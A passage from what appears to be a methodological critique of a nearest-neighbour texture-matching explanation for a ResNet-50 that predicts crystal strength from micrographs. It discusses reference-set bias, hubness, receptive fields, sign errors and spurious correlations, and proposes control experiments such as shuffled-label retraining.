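Of 123 filters, 60 received very different names from the two collections (the appendix counts 69). Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of the objects named.

The third method finds a concept direction, a direction in activation space along which a concept such as "ceiling" or "rock" increases. For 32 concepts, the directions found from the two image collections had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet each set of directions recognised its concepts well in its own collection. With hundreds of filters, many directions can separate pictures with rocks from pictures without them, and which one the method finds depends on the reference pictures.

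Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the differences come from what the collections contain. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Bedroom images in Pascal tend to be close views of a person or animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show whole rooms. To measure the mismatch with the training data, the group retrained the network's final layer on each collection to reproduce the original network's answers. The retrained network reproduced 76% of them with ADE20k and 64% with Pascal. In a similar test, a bird classifier reached 89% with bird photographs much like its training set. The group recommends reference images that resemble the training data.

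The texture collection avoids one of these problems because it has exactly 120 pictures for every word. The other problem affects it badly, since photographs of cloth and skin differ from crystal micrographs far more than one set of everyday scenes differs from another. How much the strength ranking would change with another collection is unknown. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method in only one setting, so their figures can't be applied here.

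Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) studied a milder version of the problem in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They drew 100 random samples from a reference set, with repeats allowed, and named the filters of a ResNet-50 again each time. For each filter, they report the smallest group of names that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Names from Network Dissection, the filter-naming method that Ramaswamy and colleagues had used, were more stable than those from a newer method that uses a model trained on captioned images to match filters to words. The newer method also produced some strange labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

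Resampling the 120 pictures in each class would be a useful addition to the strength study, because it would show whether the lead of "dotted" over "grid" is due to more than chance. It would not reveal the problem with "freckled", since a new sample of those pictures would again be mostly faces. It also would not replicate the 2022 result, because all the samples come from the same collection.

### Other possible reference sets

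Palmer and colleagues suggest adding natural photographs. Their network was trained on ImageNet before micrographs, so its filters were originally tuned to such pictures, and a larger collection might contain a closer match than any of the 47 textures. But a photograph of a beach has sand, waves, a horizon and perhaps people. Most classes would then have the same problem as "freckled", and the viewer would again have to work out which part of the picture matters.

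Pictures from the expert's own field would follow the advice to stay close to the training data. For the crystals, these could be micrographs labelled "pitted", "cracked" or "coarse", preferably from lots the network had not trained on, so that a match couldn't come from recognising the lot. Fracture specialists could put together such a set quickly because they already have names for the marks they look for. Crystal experts have fewer such names, and a set built around the attributes they rated for Gallagher and colleagues could leave out the detail that the network uses.

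Synthetic textures allow the most direct comparison, because one property can change while the rest stay fixed. To test models that match pictures to phrases, Wu and colleagues took ten two-colour pictures from their collection, such as dots and zebra stripes, and recoloured each with every ordered pair of 11 colours, which gave 1,100 images. The models were good at finding the right colour and pattern together, but when asked for "pink dots" they could not tell pink dots from dots of another colour on a pink background. They scored 45 to 48%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary photographs could easily have hidden this failure, because their colours and patterns vary together.

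A similar set for the strength network could contain grey dots that differ only in size, spacing or contrast. Researchers could then see which changes bring the dots closer to micrographs of strong lots and which raise the predicted stress. However, drawn dots may look so unlike crystals that the network's response to them means little. Digitally adding pits of a known size and number to real micrographs would keep the rest of the picture similar to the images the network was trained on.

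## Placing micrographs and reference images in one feature space

Palmer and colleagues pass both the micrographs and the texture photographs through the strength network and measure how close the two kinds of image are in its feature space. The meaning of this closeness is less clear.

### From an image to 2,048 numbers

An early step in ResNet-50, called max pooling, shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest output in each small neighbourhood. Four stages of filters follow. Palmer and colleagues save the activation vector at the most salient location after the pooling step and after each stage, and label the five outputs Z1 to Z5.

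Positions in the last grid are 32 pixels apart, so a 352-pixel crop gives 352/32 = 11 positions on each side. Each position has 2,048 numbers, according to the layer sizes listed in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), which applied the same network to astronomy. The other sizes also follow from the standard design.

| Output | Grid for a 352-pixel crop | Numbers in each activation vector | Width of image that can affect one vector (pixels) |
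|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | 88 by 88 | 64 | 11 |
| Z2 | 88 by 88 | 256 | 35 |
| Z3 | 44 by 44 | 512 | 91 |
| Z4 | 22 by 22 | 1,024 | 267 |
| Z5 | 11 by 11 | 2,048 | 427 |

The full Z5 output contains about 248,000 numbers, of which the procedure keeps 2,048.

The distance between a micrograph's vector $a$ and a texture picture's vector $b$ is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, extended to 2,048 dimensions:

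$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{2048}(a_k - b_k)^2}$$

This distance depends on both which filters respond and how strongly. With only two filters, a micrograph might have the vector (4, 0). Texture A activates the same filter twice as strongly, with (8, 0), while texture B activates both filters weakly, with (1, 1). The distance to A is 4 and the distance to B is about 3.2, so B is the nearer neighbour even though A has the same pattern of activity as the micrograph. Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the vectors, would rank A first, with a similarity of 1.0 for A and about 0.7 for B. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanation by example, mentions both measures as established choices. Palmer and colleagues do not compare them for this step.

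They then sort the texture pictures by distance and show the nearest few. They call this nearest-neighbour search "sample clustering", although it doesn't divide the images into groups as a clustering algorithm would. It always returns the requested number of pictures, even if none is close.

### Why the last stage

Palmer and colleagues judged that Z5 gave the best results, but they do not say how, and they give no figures for the other layers. A good reason to prefer Z5 is that, in a standard ResNet-50, only an average and a weighted sum separate it from the predicted stress. It therefore contains what remains of the image just before the prediction, while Z1 contains edges and fine grain that the later layers may ignore. Poché and colleagues trace the practice of measuring distance in a network's last hidden layer to Caruana and colleagues, who wanted the comparison to reflect the model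 as well as the data.

A texture class may also appear repeatedly among the neighbours because the last layer of a CNN tends to group texture photographs by class. Palmer and colleagues treat this repetition as a sign that the texture matters to the prediction, but it could occur even if the texture did not matter.

De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, measured this grouping on the same 5,640 pictures in 12 CNNs trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-50. For each picture and layer, they computed a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of filters respond together, summed over all positions in the image. A clustering algorithm then sorted the pictures into 47 groups without using the labels. In most networks, the groups matched the 47 words best in the last layer they examined. Even in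 that layer, a picture's group provided at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify its word, which is roughly like narrowing 47 equally likely words down to seven.

A Gram matrix differs from a single activation vector, and these networks were not trained on micrographs. Still, the result suggests that neighbours from the last layer will look more coherent than neighbours from an early one, regardless of what determines the strength prediction. If Palmer and colleagues judged "best" by how coherent the retrieved pictures looked, they would probably have chosen Z5 anyway.

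### Nearest textures for one micrograph and for a lot

Palmer and colleagues show the nine texture pictures nearest to one micrograph, and the labels "dotted" and "flecked" appear repeatedly among them. They suggest using such lists to investigate wrong predictions, because a micrograph whose neighbours are very different from those of the rest of its lot may show an abnormal region.

They also found that the neighbours of a single image were too variable to describe a lot. They give no measure of this variation, but there are obvious causes. Each micrograph shows only a small part of the lot, and the procedure describes it by a single location. A small change in the image can make a different location the most salient and replace the whole vector. To reduce this noise, they average the distance from a texture picture $t$ to all $n$ micrographs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ in the lot:

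$$\bar d(L,t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d(z_k, t)$$

Each lot has so many micrographs that a few odd images have little influence. The ten pictures nearest to one lot include several from the "lacelike" class, and Palmer and colleagues conclude that this texture is particularly similar to what the network responds to in that lot.

Averaging changes what the neighbours represent, though. The algebra is simplest for squared distances:

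$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d(z_k,t)^2 = d(\bar z,t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d(z_k,\bar z)^2$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of the lot's vectors. The last term measures how much the micrographs differ from one another and is the same for every texture. Ranking textures by average squared distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by distance from $\bar z$. Palmer and colleagues average unsquared distances, so the two rankings agree only approximately in their case.

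That average may not be near any actual micrograph. If half of a lot looked dotted and half looked striped, the textures nearest the average could resemble neither half. "Lacelike" might therefore describe most of the lot's micrographs or a midpoint between several types. To find out which, one could list the nearest textures for every micrograph in the lot and count how often "lacelike" appears.

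The last term also affects comparisons between lots. If two lots have the same average vector, the one whose micrographs vary more is farther from every texture.

### How much of the image one vector covers

Palmer and colleagues highlight the most salient patch in each retrieved picture, which invites the viewer to compare the patches. But a last-stage vector also depends on the surroundings of its patch. The whole region that can affect it is its receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the width:

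$$r = 1 + \sum_{l}(k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l}s_i$$

In this formula, $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is how many positions the filters in layer $i$ move at each step. A filter of width 3 adds two positions, which cover more pixels in later layers. In ResNet-50, the first filters add 6 pixels, the pooling step adds 4, and the four stages add 24, 56, 176 and 160, for a total width of 427 pixels. Araujo and colleagues list 483 for a version that shrinks its grids slightly earlier.

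Both figures exceed the 352-pixel crop. A vector near the centre of the grid can therefore depend on any pixel in the crop, while one in the corner can depend on a little over a third of them.

The pixels don't all affect the output equally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a central pixel can affect the output through many routes across the layers, while a pixel at the edge can do so through very few. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), Kim, Choi and colleagues measured this in ResNet-50 by computing how much each pixel influenced the centre of the last grid, averaged over many bird photographs. The influence was roughly bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically.

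If the strength network has a similar profile, the 32-pixel square under a location supplies only about 4% of the influence on its vector, and half comes from a circle about 150 pixels across, or a tenth of a millimetre on the sample. These are estimates, because the measurements used smaller images and a network trained on ImageNet. After retraining on photographs of everyday objects, ResNet-50 had a slightly narrower profile, 57 by 59 pixels.

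The area around a patch hardly matters in a picture of evenly spaced dots, since it looks like the patch, but in the "freckled" photographs the vector for a highlighted patch of cheek also depends on the nose and eyes. Adjacent locations also draw on much of the same image, so a small error in the saliency map may do less harm than the patch size suggests. A viewer should compare the broad area around each highlight, and researchers could test a match by blurring everything outside the patch and checking whether the texture remains a neighbour.

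### Colour photographs in a network tuned to micrographs

After the ImageNet training, Palmer and colleagues trained the strength network further on grey micrographs, copying each one into the red, green and blue channels because the network takes three-channel input. The texture pictures are mostly colour photographs, unlike anything in that second stage of training.

Colour may contribute to the distances. In a grey image the three channels are identical, so a filter that detects contrast between red and green has nothing to detect. If retraining left some of these filters intact, a colourful texture would activate them and a grey micrograph would not, so the two would be farther apart however similar their patterns. Palmer and colleagues do not mention converting the texture pictures to grey. Repeating the search with grey textures would show whether colour affects the results.

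Size is another uncontrolled difference. A micrograph shows a fixed area of the sample, whereas the texture photographs range from close-ups to whole walls, and their files measure between 300 and 640 pixels on a side. The network receives only pixels, so dots on cloth can match pits a thousand times smaller. But resizing a photograph changes the width of its dots in pixels and can change its neighbours in feature space. Palmer and colleagues describe how they resized the micrographs but not the textures.

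Differences that people barely notice can also change the distances between images. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, studied networks that classify a bird by measuring how close parts of its photograph are to stored examples in activation space. They trained the networks on photographs that were heavily JPEG-compressed for half of the species. When they replaced a compressed test image with the original, its similarity to the best-matching example dropped sharply, although the two versions looked nearly the same. The networks had learned to use traces of compression, which people could not tell from the matched pictures. Micrographs and web photographs also differ in noise, sharpness and file history, any of which could affect the distances.

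Poché and colleagues warn that if examples are sparse in the chosen space, even the nearest one may be too far away to be relevant. A ranked list does not show how far away it is. It would help to compare the distance between a micrograph and its nearest texture with the typical distance between micrographs from different lots. If the first distance is many times larger, the texture ranks first only because the others are even farther away.

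### Textures that are close to everything

Palmer and colleagues noticed that some textures are similar to all the micrographs' vectors, regardless of strength, and that others are not very similar to those of any lot. They suggest that patterns such as "studded" and "cracked" are present in essentially every sample, while "blotchy" and "paisley" are absent. The geometry of the feature space could also produce this result.

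In spaces with many dimensions, a few points (hubs) tend to be near neighbours of very many others, while many points (antihubs) are near neighbours of none. This is called hubness. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes software for measuring and reducing hubness, mentions odd music recommendations as one consequence.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain hubness with a bell-shaped cloud of random points centred on zero. In many dimensions, any two of the points lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

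$$d(x,y)^2 \approx |x|^2 + |y|^2$$

where $|x|$ is the distance of $x$ from the centre. Whichever $y$ one starts from, the nearest $x$ tends to be one that is relatively close to the centre, so the same central points appear in list after list. Adding more points does not help. More generally, hubs form wherever the density of points rises towards some region, because neighbours tend to lie in the denser direction.

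Salvy and colleagues found hubness in every set of image vectors they tested. One set came from Inception-v3, another CNN with vectors of 2,048 numbers. On ImageNet photographs, the 1% of images that appeared most often among the five nearest neighbours of other images did so 5.7 times as often as the average image, and 20% of images never appeared. Without hubness, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% would never appear. The strength network could be less affected, because hubness depends on how many independent ways the vectors vary, and a network trained to output one number may use far fewer than 2,048.

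The texture search uses micrographs as queries and a separate collection of textures as targets. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes a pattern in such searches where a small share of targets are nearest to many queries and others are rarely retrieved. A gap between the collections can have a similar effect even in two dimensions. St John's in Newfoundland is the nearest North American city to every town in mainland Portugal, because the towns are close together compared with the width of the Atlantic. If the micrographs form a compact group far from the textures, the textures on the near side will be closest to every micrograph.

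Checking for hubs would be easy. With nine neighbours for each of 69,894 micrographs, an average texture picture would appear in about 112 neighbour lists, so pictures that appear in many thousands are candidate hubs. One could then run unrelated images, such as photographs of furniture, through the strength network. If "studded" pictures are among their nearest neighbours too, the closeness of "studded" to every lot is weak evidence about crystals.

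There are also corrections. One method that Salvy and colleagues tested divides each distance by a measure of how close the two points usually are to their neighbours:

$$d'(x,y) = \frac{d(x,y)}{\sqrt{\mu_x\,\mu_y}}$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the average distance from $x$ to its nearest neighbours. A point that is close to everything has a small $\mu$, so the correction increases its distances relative to those of other points. Repeating the correction until all the averages were nearly equal reduced the share of antihubs from about 20% to almost zero. However, such a correction would also demote a texture that really is present in every lot.

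Hubness is mainly a problem for the lists of neighbours. The texture correlation depends on how a texture's distance changes from lot to lot, so being equally close to every lot gives a texture no advantage.

### Whether neighbouring images look alike to people

Even with a perfect list of neighbours, a person must still see what they have in common with the micrograph, which Palmer and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the colour explains the match when the model responded to the shape.

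Some evidence suggests that people and networks often agree on which images look alike. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) compared distances between network activations with a large set of human similarity judgements. These distances predicted the judgements far better than older formulas did, across several network designs and kinds of training. But people were judging which altered copy of a small image patch was less distorted, an easier task than deciding whether crystals look more like lace or a grid.

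Gao, Gan and colleagues (2020), whose work Palmer and colleagues cite as similar to their own, computed the cosine similarity between the activations of two textures at several layers, then trained a further layer to predict human ratings from those similarities. They assumed that activations contain information about perceived similarity. Their work gives less support to using raw distances from a single layer, because the added layer was trained on human ratings to combine the similarities.

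An experiment by De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) is less favourable to CNNs. They started from the same 47-class collection and used three algorithms to make synthetic versions of each picture, from coarse black-and-white patterns to close imitations. They then showed 51 people three grey images for a fifth of a second, two of one type, such as original photographs, and one of another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People easily spotted the coarse patterns but often confused the originals with the better imitations.

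The researchers then measured how well each network preserved neighbours from one type of image to another. The results correlated strongly with human accuracy for three vision transformers, but not significantly for VGG-19, an older CNN.

This is weak evidence about ResNet-50 because the study tested only one CNN, VGG-19, on only six pairs of image types, and compared versions of the same texture rather than different textures. The processing may also have put VGG-19 at a disadvantage. The researchers averaged the transformers' activations over all positions but don't mention doing so for VGG-19. The synthetic versions rearrange the pattern, so a position-by-position comparison would rate them as unlike the originals even if the network responded to the same features in both.

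Hoffmann and colleagues showed that two image patches can be close in a network's activation space without looking alike. They took a photograph in which a network had correctly matched a bird's head to a stored picture of a head, and changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. People could not see the change, but the network now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score, and still named the species correctly. They searched for these changes deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such mismatches arise by chance. Anyone can spot this error on a bird, but it could go unnoticed in a crystal micrograph, just as Hoffmann and colleagues warn it could in a medical image.

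The search is meant to find images that the network responds to in a similar way, so a match that people disagree with is not necessarily a fault and could be informative. The risk is that someone will describe the micrograph with words that fit only the matched image. Researchers could measure this risk by showing materials experts a micrograph with two sets of textures, one from its nearest neighbours and one from much farther away in the feature space, and asking which set looks more like the crystals. If the experts chose no better than chance, the words for the nearest textures would not describe anything they can see in the micrograph.

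## Correlating texture similarity with material strength

Weak lots may have the same nearest textures as strong ones, so a list of those textures doesn't show what makes a lot strong. Palmer and colleagues therefore looked for textures whose distance from the lots changes with strength. For each of the 47 texture classes, they calculated a texture correlation between −1 and 1. They interpret a positive value as a sign that the texture is more present in strong lots, and a negative value as a sign that it is more present in weak ones.

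### From distances to a correlation

The calculation begins with the average distance $\bar d(L,t)$ between the micrographs of lot $L$ and one texture picture $t$. Averaging again over the 120 pictures in texture class $T$ gives a single distance for each pairing of a lot and a class:

$$D(L,T)=\frac{1}{120}\sum_{t\in T}\bar d(L,t)$$

Each class has 30 of these distances, one per lot. Palmer and colleagues standardise them by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and they do the same with the 30 peak stresses. The peak stresses have a standard deviation of 419 psi, the same as the error from always predicting the mean, so a lot with a peak stress of 2,000 psi has a standardised stress of about 1.

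They then take the cosine similarity between the standardised stresses $w_L$ and the standardised texture values $y_L$:

$$s=\frac{\sum_L w_L\,y_L}{\sqrt{\sum_L w_L^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_L y_L^2}}=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{L} w_L\,y_L$$

The two expressions are equal because the squares of 30 standardised values add up to 30. The result is Pearson's correlation, the usual measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

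Pearson's correlation doesn't depend on how much a texture's distance changes between lots. One texture might be half as far from the strongest lot as from the weakest, and another only 1% closer to the strongest. Both would have a perfect correlation if their distance changed linearly with strength.

The peak stresses come from the compression tests, and the network is used only to calculate the distances. Using measured instead of predicted stresses makes little difference if the network reproduces the measured stress of all its training lots. But when the network's prediction for a lot is wrong, the measured stress describes the material rather than the network's response to it. Palmer and colleagues set out to explain predictions, so the predicted stress would have suited their aim better.

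### The ranking of textures and the resemblance between lots

These are the ten highest and ten lowest correlations:

| Highest | Correlation | Lowest | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotted | 0.84 | braided | −0.91 |
| grid | 0.83 | stratified | −0.91 |
| crosshatched | 0.83 | bumpy | −0.90 |
| flecked | 0.81 | wrinkled | −0.90 |
| chequered | 0.81 | freckled | −0.88 |
| woven | 0.79 | smeared | −0.88 |
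| cobwebbed | 0.78 | interlaced | −0.85 |
| perforated | 0.78 | veined | −0.83 |
| lacelike | 0.78 | spiralled | −0.74 |
| bubbly | 0.76 | crystalline | −0.70 |

All 20 correlations are at least 0.70 in absolute value, which is high for measurements on real materials. "Woven" and "interlaced" are at opposite ends although they mean nearly the same thing, much like "flecked" and "freckled".

The order within each column is uncertain. With 30 lots, the standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.69 to 0.92, which includes every value in the left-hand column. Because all the classes share the same lots, comparing "dotted" with "grid" fairly would require repeatedly resampling the lots and recalculating both correlations each time.

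Palmer and colleagues also compared the lots with one another by measuring the similarity of their profiles, each made up of 47 numbers, one per texture class. When they ordered the lots by peak stress, the similarities formed two blocks. Lots with below-average peak stress had profiles similar to one another's, as did lots with above-average peak stress, but profiles from different groups matched poorly. They take this as evidence of a fundamental difference in texture between weak and strong lots.

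### Signs and dimensions in the written method

The quantity $D(L,T)$ is a distance, so it gets smaller as a lot gets closer to a texture. But Palmer and colleagues call the standardised values "texture similarities" and treat a high correlation as evidence that strong lots contain the texture. They don't mention reversing the sign. If they used the distances as defined, every result means the opposite, and strong lots are close to "braided" and far from "dotted".

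They may well have reversed the sign without saying so. Gallagher and colleagues found more fine detail in the micrographs of strong lots, which suggests that strong lots are close to "flecked" and weak lots are close to "smeared", rather than the reverse. This is only weak evidence, because images that are close in the feature space don't necessarily look alike. The distances from "dotted" to the weakest lot, N, and to the strongest, AM, would settle whether the sign was reversed.

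The stated dimensions can't be right either. The paper describes one vector of 47 entries per lot and says these match the vector of peak stresses, which has 30 entries. A cosine can only be computed between vectors of equal length, so the calculation requires 47 vectors of length 30, one per texture class. This could be a writing slip. The paper also gives the number of texture pictures as 47 × 5 = 5,640, but 5,640 is 47 × 120.

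The slip matters if the standardisation followed the layout in the text, because standardising within each lot would make its 47 values add up to zero. The 47 covariances with peak stress would then also add up to zero, so if some textures correlated positively, others would have to correlate negatively. Even if strong lots were closer than weak lots to all 47 classes, about half of the classes might have negative values. A negative value for "braided" would only mean that strong lots were far from it relative to other textures. Standardising across lots, as the formula requires, does not force the covariances to add up to zero.

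### Perfect correlations without any resemblance

This invented example shows how geometry alone can produce large correlations. Suppose a network places three lots on a single axis, at −1, 0 and 1, in order of strength. In the table, "closeness" is the distance with its sign reversed.

| Texture's position | Distance to weak lot | Distance to middle lot | Distance to strong lot | Correlation of distance with strength | Correlation of closeness with strength |
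|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

The texture at 0 coincides with the middle lot and is the nearest of the four to the lots overall, yet it has no correlation with strength. The textures at 3 and −3 lie well beyond all the lots and have perfect correlations. The calculation doesn't depend on what the pictures show, so a photograph of a sofa at position 3 would also have a perfect correlation.

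Web photographs differ from micrographs in many ways unrelated to strength, so they probably lie far from the axis. If a texture is at position $\tau$ along the axis and at distance $h$ to the side of it, its distance from a lot at position $x$ is

$$d=\sqrt{(x-\tau)^2+h^2}$$

With $\tau=3$ and $h=10$, the distances to the three lots are 10.77, 10.44 and 10.20. The strongest lot is only 5% closer than the weakest, but the correlation is −0.996. A texture can therefore top the ranking even when it is far from every lot and nearly the same distance from each.

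The network associates the activations from a texture at 3 on the axis with high strength, and those from a texture at −3 with low strength. But beyond the strongest and weakest lots, moving a texture farther out barely changes its correlation, so we can't tell from the ranking which of two such textures is more like the crystals. This small change also means that 20 high correlations may all come from the same ordering of the lots, so they don't count as 20 separate discoveries.

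A single axis would also produce the two blocks of similar lots. Suppose four lots lie at −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1 on this axis, and we measure their closeness to the textures at 3 and −3 relative to the average lot. Their profiles are (−1, 1), (−0.2, 0.2), (0.2, −0.2) and (1, −1). The two weak lots have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other and −1 with both strong lots, even though the lot at −0.2 is much closer in strength to the one at 0.2 than to the one at −1. The profiles therefore divide sharply at the average even when strength varies gradually, and the average is where Palmer and colleagues found the division.

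The lots could instead belong to two different kinds of crystal. In that case, peak stress and the distance to "dotted" could correlate across all the lots even if they were unrelated within each kind. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) demonstrates this problem with simulated data. It takes two unrelated quantities, divides the samples into two groups of ten, and moves the groups apart on both quantities. The overall correlation rises as the gap grows. With two equal groups whose averages are four within-group standard deviations apart on both quantities, the expected correlation is 0.8. A plot of peak stress against the distance to "dotted" for all 30 lots would show whether the points form a line or two clumps, but Palmer and colleagues provide charts for only six lots.

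### Why training produces a strength axis

Any network that predicts strength well must have some strength axis. In a standard ResNet-50, the predictions can rise with the measured stress only if the average outputs of the last filters shift in the direction set by the final weights. The texture calculation uses the activation vector at one location instead of the average over the grid, so the shift may be less regular in that vector.

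This axis dominates the feature space if the activation vectors vary little in other directions, as research on *regression collapse* suggests they may. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks on six tasks. Two of the tasks involved predicting a single number from an image, either a person's age from a face or a car's speed from a simulated camera view. By the end of training, the last-layer vectors for each of these two tasks lay almost on a straight line. The collapse occurred only with weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, but a small amount was enough.

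Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in layers before the last one. They measured how much of the variation lay outside the main directions. For a network with one output, their measure is

$$1-\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the activation vectors along their $k$th principal component. The principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by decreasing variance. A result near 0 means that almost all the variation lies along one line.

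Their experiments also give a reason to doubt that the strength network collapsed completely. A ResNet-18 that predicted speed and steering collapsed with a weight decay of 0.005. With 0.0005 or less, it still predicted accurately but didn't collapse. Palmer and colleagues used 0.0002. The comparison isn't decisive, because the weight decay needed for collapse differs between tasks, and the face network collapsed with 0.0005. Collapse also appeared only after the training and test errors had levelled off. Palmer and colleagues kept the version with the best validation score, which may have come from before that point.

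Zha, Cao and colleagues (2022) observed much less order. In *Rank-N-Contrast*, they report that ordinary training leaves the vectors of regression networks fragmented. When a network had to predict temperature, similar temperatures did not form a continuous sequence in the feature space. They developed a training method to put the vectors in order.

One could calculate Rangamani and Unal's measure for the strength network in minutes from the saved activation vectors. If 95% of the variation between lots lay along one direction, the texture correlations would add little beyond each texture's position on the strength axis. At 40%, the correlations could reflect more of the other differences between textures.

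### Ruling out chance

The high correlations are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Palmer and colleagues averaged the images in each lot before computing the correlation across 30 lots. The lot is the right unit because each one has only one peak stress. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against counting repeated observations as independent. In their example, a correlation across 10 participants must exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant, but counting each person twice lowers the threshold to 0.44. Treating all 69,894 micrographs as independent would have lowered the threshold for Palmer and colleagues to less than 0.01.

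With 30 lots, the threshold for a single texture is about 0.36. Testing 47 textures makes it more likely that at least one will pass this threshold by chance, so the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted 5% error rate by 47. This raises the threshold to about 0.57, and all 20 correlations in the table still exceed it.

However, the network learned its features from the 30 peak stresses, and these thresholds assume that the feature space is independent of them. Makin and Orban de Xivry call it circular analysis when researchers use a set of data to define a measure and then test the measure on the same data. Palmer and colleagues chose the last network stage because it gave the "best results", which could add to the problem if they judged the stages by the size of their correlations.

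*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes the two problems. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparent brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper calls this the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a network that has learned nothing relevant.

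One of its experiments shows the difference. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer of BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every layer did much better than guessing. But when they repeated the analysis 100 times with random weights in BERT, no layer of the trained model was significantly better than the random versions.

### Shuffled strengths and held-out lots

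A similar test for the textures would shuffle the peak stresses among the lots before training. All the micrographs in a lot would still share one label, but it would be another lot's stress. A new network would learn these false strengths, and the texture correlations would use them too. Adebayo and colleagues showed that CNNs can memorise shuffled labels, and this network would need to learn only 30 values.

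If "dotted" or any other texture still reached a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9, the size of the published correlations would be weak evidence about crystals. Shuffling the strengths after training would not test this, because the axis in the existing network follows the true strengths. The correlations would nearly always drop, making the original result look convincing whether or not it came from geometry.

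*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for the result:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled networks that do at least as well}}{1+\text{number of shuffled networks}}$$

The test statistic could be the largest absolute value among the 47 correlations, which would also correct for the number of textures. With 20 shuffled networks, the p-value can be as low as 1/21, just under 0.05. Gallagher and colleagues trained 30 networks for their leave-one-lot-out test, so training 20 more would be feasible.

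The ranking might contain information even if its correlations were no larger than the shuffled ones. To check this, researchers could train several networks on the true strengths with different random settings. If "dotted" was always on the strong side and "braided" always on the weak side, their positions would reflect something consistent in the data. With shuffled strengths, the positions should vary from one network to the next.

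Training on 20 lots and calculating the texture correlations on the other ten would show whether the ranking depends on the network recognising its training lots. The test would be rather weak, since only correlations above 0.63 would be significant, and a network trained on 20 lots predicts less well than one trained on 29. Pooling results from the 30 leave-one-lot-out networks is hard because each network has its own feature space, with distances on a different scale.

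A high correlation between texture similarity and strength on new lots would rule out memorisation, but it could still result from the geometry of the network's feature space. Gallagher and colleagues' network has an error of 206 psi on new lots, compared with a standard deviation of 419 psi, which implies a correlation of at least 0.87 between predicted and measured stress. A network this accurate places new lots along its strength axis in roughly the right order, so similarity to any picture far out along that axis would correlate highly with strength, even if the picture showed a sofa.

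### Feature spaces that contain no strength axis by design

The most direct way to remove the built-in axis is to measure the distances in a network that was never trained on strength data. The closest comparison would be ResNet-50 with the ImageNet weights that Palmer and colleagues started from. If strong lots were also closer to "dotted" in that network's feature space, training on strength could not be the reason.

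In *Machine learning of microstructure–property relationships in materials*, Whitman and Latypov (2025) tested three newer general-purpose vision transformers, CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM, without adapting them to materials. They passed each image through a transformer, compressed the resulting vector, and fitted a simple formula to predict a mechanical property from it. To predict the hardness of nickel and cobalt alloys, they used 149 electron micrographs from 19 published papers. The average error was 13.5% with DINOv2, 17.2% with a CNN trained to classify micrographs, and 17.9% with a standard statistical description of the alloy's structure.

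General-purpose features were less successful on a second task, predicting the stiffness of 5,900 simulated materials. The best transformer, SAM, had an error of 25.1%, compared with 24.1% for the statistical description. Still, both experiments show that a feature space can contain information about mechanical properties without any training on them. The best hardness model used 34 combined features, so this information didn't lie along one obvious axis.

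Two recent projects use such features to compare the surfaces themselves. *AutoRASOR* (2026) describes a system that operates electron microscopes automatically and uses DINOv3 to measure the similarity of small patches. It reports that these comparisons agree with human visual judgement, but only on the basis of inspecting examples. The *MPEX AI Digital Twins Milestone Report* (2026) describes using DINOv2 to compare surface structure and cracks in micrographs. If these features match what people see, the similarity they measure between a micrograph and a photograph of a dotted texture would be easier to interpret than similarity measured by the strength network.

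The drawback is that this would explain the material rather than the network. A correlation in DINOv2's feature space could show that strong lots look more dotted, but the strength network might rely on something else. Agreement between the two rankings would be the most informative result, because it would connect a visible difference between the lots to the network's own features.

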